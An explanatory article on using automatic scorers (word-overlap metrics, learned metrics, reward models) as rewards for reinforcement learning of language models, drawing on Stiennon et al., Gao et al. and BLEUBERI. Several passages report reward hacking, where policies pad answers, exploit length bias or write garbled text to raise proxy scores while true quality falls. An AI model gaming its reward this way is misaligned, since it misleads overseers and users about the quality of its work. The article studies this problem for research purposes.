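# Automatic scorers in place of human feedback for training language models by reinforcement learning

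## How a score trains a language model, and why open-ended text is hard to score

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. This teaches it what people tend to write, both good and bad, so they usually add a later stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, a scorer gives each answer a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities to make answers with high numbers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the number the *reward*.

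A short program can often compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code by comparing the result with a known solution or by running tests. No such program exists for a summary, a short story or a piece of medical advice, and people read too slowly to grade every answer. Developers therefore use an automatic *scorer*, which may be a formula, a model that imitates people's choices, or a second language model instructed to grade. The scorer produces a number called a *proxy score*, which stands in for the *true quality* that the designers want. The proxy score can differ from the true quality, and training tends to widen the gap.

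### One training step

Training runs as a loop. The system takes a prompt, such as a request to summarise a forum post, from a large set. The policy writes several answers, which differ because each token is chosen partly at random. The scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly, and the loop repeats with the updated policy and other prompts.

Many recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.

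If the policy writes four answers and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives *advantages* of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the fourth answer and lowers it for those in the other three, most strongly in the first. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, so a single lucky sample cannot change the model much.

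The absolute level of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages, so a scorer that overrates all four answers by the same amount changes nothing. Bunching the scores together doesn't matter either, and rewards of 0.47, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.55 yield exactly the same four advantages. This helps when the scorer's differences are accurate but too small. But when the four answers are about equally good and the small differences are arbitrary, the update pushes the policy just as strongly in an arbitrary direction.

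Most versions of the loop also include a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At OpenAI in 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, computed the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

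where r is the scorer's number, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes the answer, π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β the strength of the charge. If β is 0.05 and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the charge is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15. An answer with a raw score of 1.0 then earns 0.85. *DeepSeekMath* puts the charge into the training objective instead of the reward, to the same end.

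According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering and to keep its answers similar to those the scorer was trained on. How much it helps is uncertain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the penalty's strength and found that it worked much like stopping the training earlier. For a given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

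### Too many answers for people to grade

The training loop needs a very large number of scores. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used up to roughly 100,000 graded answers to train a model directly on an expert's scores, with a stronger model standing in for the expert. The number can be much higher. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and had about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through them would require about 9.2 million scores.

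Grading the answers from one training run by hand would take years of work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared pieces of finished work such as reports and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour. At one hour each, 100,000 gradings would take one person 48 working years of 2,080 hours. A short story takes less time to grade than a slide deck, but even at five minutes per answer, grading one run would take four working years, and developers rarely get a run right the first time.

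Human graders also couldn't score the answers in advance, because the policy produced by step 199 generates the answers at step 200. They would have to grade during training, while the hardware sat idle.

### Why open-ended text resists a score

In mathematics, a program can often replace slow graders, because a *verifier* only has to check whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Open-ended text has no such definite answer to check against.

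Open-ended text is hard to score partly because many different answers are good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) isolates this difficulty in part of its test for *reward models*, which are models trained on comparisons between answers to give any new answer a number. That part uses prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the spread among the right answers smaller than the gap between right and wrong. The second condition matters because of the arithmetic above. If all the sampled answers are real rainbow colours and "red" scores slightly higher, GRPO turns that small difference into a full-strength push towards always answering "red". A designer can list the rainbow colours and check the scores, but nobody can list all the good stories. *Artificial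 Hivemind* (2025) also found that the ratings of reward models and other automatic graders tracked human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality.

Quality also has several parts, which can conflict. To learn why people preferred some summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, alongside overall quality. A longer summary covers more but takes longer to read, and they concede that how to weigh one against the other is somewhat arbitrary. Patwardhan and colleagues found the same problem in office work. Among the models they compared, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Which model did better depends on how much a misplaced chart matters relative to a wrong total. A single reward has to fix the relative weights of these qualities,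 whether or not anyone chose those weights deliberately.

Open-ended text is also hard to score because similar wording does not reliably indicate similar meaning. "The trial found no evidence of harm" and "The trial found evidence of harm" differ by one short word and contradict each other. "Patients on treatment fared no worse" shares only the word "no" with the first sentence but is close to it in meaning. A program that measures resemblance between texts can therefore score a contradiction far too high or a paraphrase far too low.

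Even a careful reader may need specialist knowledge or a lot of checking to tell a good answer from a bad one. The tasks in GDPval's public set came with up to 17 reference files, and a grader who skips the files can judge only whether the work looks competent. An automatic grader may also be unable to check the work. OpenAI built one for the benchmark and marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by it, some because they required internet access, which the grader did not have.

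People also disagree about which summary is better. On a subset of the comparisons, the labelers Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), even though they had defined the task and the summaries were shorter than 48 tokens. Random choice would give 50% agreement.

GDPval later found similar agreement among professionals on harder material, at 70.8%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because GDPval gives half credit when only one of two graders calls a tie. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports higher agreement on choosing the better of two stories, between 76.8% and 84.8% depending on the pair of annotators, although this task sounds more subjective than judging summaries or office work.

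The likely explanation is that agreement depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. The story comparisons were between a newly trained model and its untrained baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues saw the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work graders could easily tell from an expert's. This is a problem for training because a policy's answers to one prompt all come from the same model and may well be close in quality. Close pairs are also more useful for teaching a scorer fine distinctions. For that reason, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept only the two best research reports for each of their more than 5,000 questions in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. At least three experts then judged every pair, and the majority decided.

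People still disagree about answers when the standard is written down. In HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, physicians decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion, which should be easier than choosing between two answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined 29,511 such cases and found disagreement in 22.5% of them. The rate rose to 30% for criteria about whether the answer sought missing context.

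Because people disagree about which answer is better, even a perfect scorer, one that always picks the answer most people would prefer, would not always match one person's verdict. The researchers' 73% agreement rate can be used to estimate how often it would. If every pair of answers were equally difficult, each person would side with the majority with some probability *p*, and two people would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.73 gives p ≈ 0.84, so the perfect scorer would match one person about 84% of the time. If instead some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, it would match one person only 73% of the time. The ceiling lies somewhere between these two figures, so a scorer that agrees with individual people three times in four is already near it.

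### Why good ranking does not make a good reward

Doing well on a fixed set of answers does not show that such a scorer can replace a human grader in training. The test measures how often the scorer errs on those answers, but training pushes the model toward any answers that score highly, including those the scorer overrates.

The effect appears even in the mildest form of optimisation, *best-of-n* sampling, in which the system draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because variances add. Given two random answers, this scorer picks the better one exactly 75% of the time, about as often as the people in the studies above.

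If we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, how much better is it? The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score exceeds the average by 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5 units. Quality and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of that gain. The winner is 1.25 units better than a typical answer, and its score overstates its quality by another 1.25. With a perfect scorer, the winner would be 1.77 units better than a typical answer. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that quality's share of the gain equals its share of the total variance.

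The scorer's errors average zero across all the answers, but they average above zero among the highest-scoring answers, because an answer can score high either by being good or by being overrated.

In this model, each extra draw still improves quality a little. With the best of 1,000 answers, the proxy score rises by about 4.6 units and quality by 2.3. Independent, normally distributed error can make the proxy score misleading, but it can never make quality fall, as it does in practice. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human and trained smaller ones on its judgements, so that they could track both the true score, given by the large model, and the proxy score. As they optimised against the smaller models, the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern regular enough for them to fit curves to it. This is called *over-optimisation*.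 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats KL divergence from the starting model as a budget, beyond which performance can level off or get worse.

So the damage must come from another kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the comparisons a reward model learned from. The model may then have learned simply that length is good. This works within the range of lengths in those comparisons, but beyond it the policy earns more and more reward for padding, and each update moves it further outside the range. They report seeing this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. Earning a high proxy score through a feature that is not part of true quality, such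 as padding, is called *reward hacking*.

A scorer's accuracy may depend more on such surface features than its test results indicate. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts in which both texts were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Without those cues, standard reward models picked the text that people preferred only 52.7% of the time. *Generative reward models*, which write an assessment before giving a verdict, did much better, but their accuracy varied widely by genre.

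Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a scorer than best-of-n selection. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, each time on a policy that has already shifted towards the previous winners. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with how well each one picked the best of 16 answers. When they trained policies by PPO against 17 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark predicted the results much less well. Low scores did identify the weakest reward models, but decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. They conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite but "not sufficient".

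Other papers suggest why a scorer's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes that benchmarks use answers from many sources, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that ranking accuracy counts every mistake as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and a few help. Weighting mistakes by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still weakly. For *LLM judges*, language models prompted to grade answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test measures at most whether the judge rewards the flaw, and it predicted poorly which flaws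 a policy would go on to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges' scores on a fixed test set poorly predicted how useful they were in training.

### Labels and judgment

An automatic scorer replaces human labels, the hundreds of thousands of individual verdicts used in a training run. Human judgment about what counts as good is harder to remove, but it enters earlier, in fewer places, and usually costs much less. A formula that compares texts needs a *reference answer*, one that somebody accepted as good. A reward model generalises from comparisons, and a verifier needs the right result to check against. A *rubric*, or list of grading criteria, reflects its writer's view of what matters. An LLM judge needs no new labels, but it learned from text that people wrote, and somebody had to write its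 grading instructions.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs human work, but they aim to do that work only once. Experts chose between reports for a few thousand questions, and the researchers used those choices to train a model that writes a rubric for any new question, so that an expert doesn't have to write each one by hand.

Collecting human judgments only once makes it matter more whose judgments they are. In an earlier project that used the same approach as Stiennon and colleagues, the trained model wrote summaries that the labelers thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked agreement throughout, so the 77% is partly a result of that effort. Gao and colleagues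 name the same gap, between what labelers choose and what people actually want, as a second source of over-optimisation that their experiment could not measure. A more accurate reward model would not have closed this gap, because it would have reproduced the labelers' mistakes more faithfully.

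## Word-overlap metrics as the reward: ROUGE and BLEU

The simplest automatic scorers for open-ended text count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers use ROUGE mainly for summaries and BLEU mainly for translations. They first used both to compare finished systems, and later as rewards for training new ones.

### Counting shared words

Both metrics count *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the answer:

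ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference.

A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the share of the reference that the answer matches. Adding words to an answer can never lower recall, so researchers often combine it with precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that match the reference.

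BLEU is built on precision. It takes the precision pₙ for runs of one, two, three and four words, calculates their geometric mean and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Here c is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because a very short answer can have perfect precision. A two-word answer has a BP of exp(1 − 5/2), or 0.22, against a five-word reference. An n-gram is counted as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it more often doesn't help. If there are several references, an n-gram can match any of them.

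Suppose the reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure". The false answer "the drug raises blood pressure" shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.8 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.5. The correct answer "the drug reduces blood pressure" gets the same scores, because ROUGE treats both "reduces" and "raises" as words that don't match "lowers". "Hypertension eases with this medicine" is also correct but scores zero. If a policy wrote these three answers in one GRPO group, the update would reinforce the false answer as strongly as the correct near-copy and make the paraphrase less likely.

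The false answer also has a BLEU of zero, but only because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a zero for any run length makes the whole product zero. BLEU was meant for scoring a whole test set, where this rarely matters because the counts are pooled over thousands of sentences. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, so developers either smooth the counts or change the formula. Google's version, GLEU, pools all runs of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. In the example, 6 of 14 runs match, which gives 0.43.

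### Early experiments

Overlap metrics were attractive as rewards because a short program could compute them with little computing power, and the references already existed. News sites had published headlines and summary points, and translators had produced millions of sentence pairs. In ordinary training on these texts, a model learns to predict the next word of a reference but never practices continuing from its own words. With reinforcement learning, developers could instead score the model's complete text on the same metric they would later use to evaluate it.

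Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook tried this on headline writing, German–English translation and image captioning in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Starting from a random policy never worked, because a model choosing among thousands of words at random almost never earns any reward. They therefore first trained the model to predict the references, then applied reinforcement learning to the last few words of each sentence and extended it backwards a few words at a time. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on headlines, and BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on captions. Both metrics are usually multiplied by 100, as they are here.

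These gains are on the metrics that served as rewards, and they did not always carry over to other metrics. Training the headline writer on ROUGE lowered its BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8, although both metrics compare the output with the same reference headline. Training on BLEU raised both scores.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised BLEU but not human ratings. Engineers first trained a model on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, then refined it with GLEU as the reward. They sampled 15 translations of each sentence and subtracted the mean score from each translation's score, much as GRPO does now. For a combination of eight such models, refinement raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after.

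The gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice. An older system in the same comparison had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so moving from the old system to the new one raised the rating by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14 rating points. Noise could hide a difference of that size in a sample of 500 sentences, and Google's engineers list the small sample as one possible explanation, along with a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. Because of their doubts, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

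The result was clearer for summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on 287,113 news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
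|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of a Formula 1 race scored 50.0, against 41.6 for the conventionally trained model's, but ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Stray common words can raise the score by lengthening the sequence that matches the reference, even if they don't form a sentence. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward, since the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

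Combining the two objectives fixed the problem. Next-word prediction penalises text that nobody would write, so it acts much like the KL penalty. The combined model scored 1.3 ROUGE points lower than the model trained on the reward alone, but it had the best human ratings of the three.

### OpenAI's test of ROUGE

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE agreed with their labelers' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Both summaries came from the same model, as they do in training. When the model had only learned to imitate reference summaries, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. Always choosing the longer summary did about as well, at 54% for one model and 57% for another.

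When the pairs came from a model trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to 49.9%, about chance. These pairs were harder for people too, and labelers agreed with one another only 60.4% of the time (±5.9 points). One of OpenAI's reward models still matched labelers' choices 62.3% of the time, so an automatic scorer could do better than chance on these pairs.

They also used ROUGE for best-of-n selection, with up to 2,048 summaries per post. The quality of the selected summaries, as judged by labelers, peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with a reward model, then declined much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it compared each candidate with a human-written summary of the same post, while the reward models had only the post.

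### Learned metrics for translation

One response to these failures was to replace counting word overlaps with a model. COMET, a translation metric, converts the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small network uses these to predict a human rating. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of earlier systems' translations. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), COMET's scores have tracked human judgments consistently better than BLEU's across many language pairs. A version called CometKiwi doesn't need a reference.

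*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that a metric like CometKiwi is effectively a reward model. On a hard test of choosing the translation that people had rated higher, CometKiwi, which is small and fairly old, roughly matched the two best larger models on German and beat them on Chinese. It can therefore replace BLEU as a reward, but like any reward model it can be over-optimised.

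Finding out whether that has happened requires repeating Google's comparison by showing human raters translations from before and after training. Automatic evaluation is a weak substitute. *PAMT* (2026), which presents a translation system trained by reinforcement learning, measures quality with COMET, CometKiwi and a language model prompted to mark errors as a human annotator would. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) uses two learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-24, and describes their agreement only as additional *automatic* evidence. Two models that learned from human ratings may overrate the same things, so a system trained on COMET or MetricX could score higher on either without people rating its translations higher.

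### BLEUBERI: BLEU with better references

The strongest case for plain word overlap is *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. The researchers first tested BLEU on 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The site has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters matched it 77.6% of the time (75.6% in the paper's introduction), and always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time.

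BLEU may have done so much better here than ROUGE did at OpenAI because the references were better, but the pairs were probably also easier, since Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models. Even the length rule did about ten points better here than on the Reddit summaries. The 74.2% is therefore probably too optimistic as a guide to training.

The training results are better evidence. Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly about writing, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. People had written 45% of the references in the larger set, and language models had written the rest. The researchers then ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt and one of three rewards: BLEU, the score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, or random numbers. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate the references. The table gives average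 scores on four benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Starting model | Before | Random reward | Imitation | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | – | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU came within 2.4 points of training with the reward model on both Qwen models and did slightly better on Llama, where plain imitation did best. The runs with random rewards show that not every reward would have produced these gains. Scoring with BLEU was also up to 48 times faster than with the reward model. On an automatic check of factual claims, the 7B model trained with BLEU beat the one trained with the reward model on two of three sets of questions and matched it on the third.

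The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model had written which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the reward-model-trained model in 47.5% of pairs, which is more often than they preferred the BLEU-trained one if they rated more than 5% of pairs as ties. The comparison supports the claim that the two models are of roughly similar quality. It does not show how much human ratings rose during training, because the annotators did not compare either model with the starting one.

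### When overlap is informative

BLEUBERI differs from the earlier failures largely in how good its references are compared with the answers. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU matched users' preferences more than 72% of the time when it used a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With references from a very small model, the match rate fell to 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. In effect, the designers used their own judgment of quality when they chose which model would write the references.

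The same reasoning explains why ROUGE's agreement fell to chance at OpenAI. Labelers preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the references, so resemblance to a reference no longer indicated a better summary. That model scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation-trained models it had surpassed. References can also be poor from the start. On the news dataset that Paulus and colleagues used, OpenAI's labelers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the reference scored far below the first three sentences and found that 13 references omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

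Overlap scoring also relies on good answers resembling the reference in wording and length. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. A verifier is a better scorer there. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far stronger model than the small one above, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers and produced agreement of only 69.5%. Additional references help because they cover more of the acceptable wordings.

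BLEU is probably most useful early in training, while some of the policy's answers still miss the point of the prompt. Chang and colleagues observed that their starting models often failed to follow instructions, and an answer that ignores the question will usually share fewer phrases with a good reference than one that addresses it. Once all the answers are competent, their overlap scores differ mostly because of wording. The main runs made a single pass through 5,000 prompts, with about 40,000 answers scored, and Chang and colleagues list training time among the factors they did not fully explore. It is not known how long BLEU can keep rising before quality starts to fall, as it did with ROUGE.

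## A reward model trained on human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation experiment

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so it needs no reference answer, unlike ROUGE and BLEU. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation experiment at OpenAI remains one of the clearest demonstrations of the method and includes an early measurement of how it fails.

### Collecting the comparisons

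The material came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the influence of length on people's judgments. They then trained GPT-3-style language models to imitate the summaries. These *supervised* models were the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and the baseline for judging the results of reinforcement learning.

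Next, labellers hired through a freelancing site and two labelling companies read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The summaries came from the current policy, the starting model, the people who wrote the posts and other baselines. The instructions defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who will never read it. Comparing summaries avoids a problem with marks out of ten, since two people who use the scale differently can still agree on which summary is better.

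The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained their models on everything collected so far. By the end they had 64,832 comparisons.

### Turning choices into scores

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a supervised model and added an output layer that produces a single number r. Training lowers this loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

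The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability, namely the reward model's estimate of how likely a labeler is to choose the first summary. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the labeler made. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign. Minimising that version would teach the model to prefer the worse summary.)

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.2 and the other one 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The strength of the correction to the scores is 1 − σ, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The model therefore learns most from the comparisons it gets wrong and very little from those it already predicts confidently.

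The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. To set a zero point, the researchers shifted the scores so that the Reddit authors' own summaries averaged 0. The model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will choose a summary that scores 1 over one that scores 0.

### Training the policy

The researchers trained the policy with PPO. The reward model gives one score for the whole summary, but PPO has to update the probability of every token. A second network, the value network, therefore estimates at each token what the finished summary will score, and PPO reinforces tokens that lead to a better result than estimated. The researchers started the value network as a copy of the reward model and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because sharing them could have damaged the policy early in training.

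They subtracted the KL penalty described earlier from each score. The penalty's strength, β, determines how far the policy can drift from the starting model. If training fully maximised the penalised reward, the policy would choose each summary with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β), where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of writing it. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two summaries whose scores are half a point apart. At β = 0.05, the final policy would write the higher-scoring one e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. At β = 0.5, the ratio would be 2.7. With a weak penalty, a modest difference in score, which may be an error, can therefore almost completely determine what the policy writes.

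### Results

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit authors. They preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters in 61% of comparisons, and those from a supervised model ten times as large in 43%. A feedback-trained policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top score for overall quality to 45% of that policy's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human-written ones.

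Some of the improvement came from length, because the feedback-trained models learned to write longer summaries within the limit. They improved most on coverage. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7B feedback and supervised models. When they adjusted for length, the rate at which labelers preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7B model. Whether the extra length is a flaw depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity.

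The policy also transferred to news articles, which it had not been trained on. The 6.7B model's summaries were nearly as good as those of a same-sized model trained on news summaries, despite being only about half as long.

These comparisons have two limits. OpenAI's labelers supplied both the training choices and the final verdicts, so the results show that the policy learned what those labelers liked, and another group might have wanted something else. Less human effort also went into the supervised models. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on summaries that people had written carefully in the same number of hours, but the researchers could not afford to collect them.

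### What the labels saved

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, at a few minutes per comparison, and a good deal of the researchers' own time. The reward model then scored every summary the policy wrote during training, so people did not have to. Researchers could reuse it for another policy, another setting of β or a restarted run. Training the 6.7B policy by reinforcement learning still took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

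More comparisons made the reward models more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy in predicting labelers' choices, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8. An eightfold increase in data therefore added a little over 3 points. With 64,000 comparisons, the 6.7B reward model was approaching the accuracy of a single human at predicting other people's choices.

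The reward model had also learned more than surface features. On news summaries, which were absent from its training data, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, it preferred the original in 97.2% of cases, although the swap barely changes the word overlap.

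In another test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model had a stronger bias towards length than the labelers did, and reinforcement learning could exploit it.

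### Measuring over-optimisation

To find out how much such errors matter, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different β, and had labelers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Policies that stayed near the starting model improved. With more optimisation, labelers' preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually policies with higher average scores wrote summaries that labelers liked less.

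Each point on that curve required many human comparisons, which is why Gao and colleagues, as described earlier, let a large reward model stand in for the labelers. It had 6 billion parameters. The smaller reward models, which they trained on 90,000 of its verdicts on answers to general instructions, had between 3 million and 3 billion. The large model's score, measured from the starting policy's average, is the true score R. They plotted R against

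d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. The scores followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α determines how fast true quality rises with distance, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of their runs. They fitted both constants separately for each method.

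The peak lies where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it comes at d = 2.5, where KL is 6.25 and R is 1.25. The divergence of best-of-n depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A KL of 6.25 therefore corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises KL to 10 and lowers R to 1.16.

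For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, and the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, where KL is 20 and R is 1.79. A policy that moves twice as far from the starting model scores only 1.10. The higher and later peak in this example matches Gao and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, but eventually reached a higher true score. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

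The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the true scores well in an experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the origin, so it probably does not describe the first few updates.

The two constants correspond roughly to the two kinds of error described earlier. Independent noise lowers α, while Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for reward models of all sizes, but β shrank steadily as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline.

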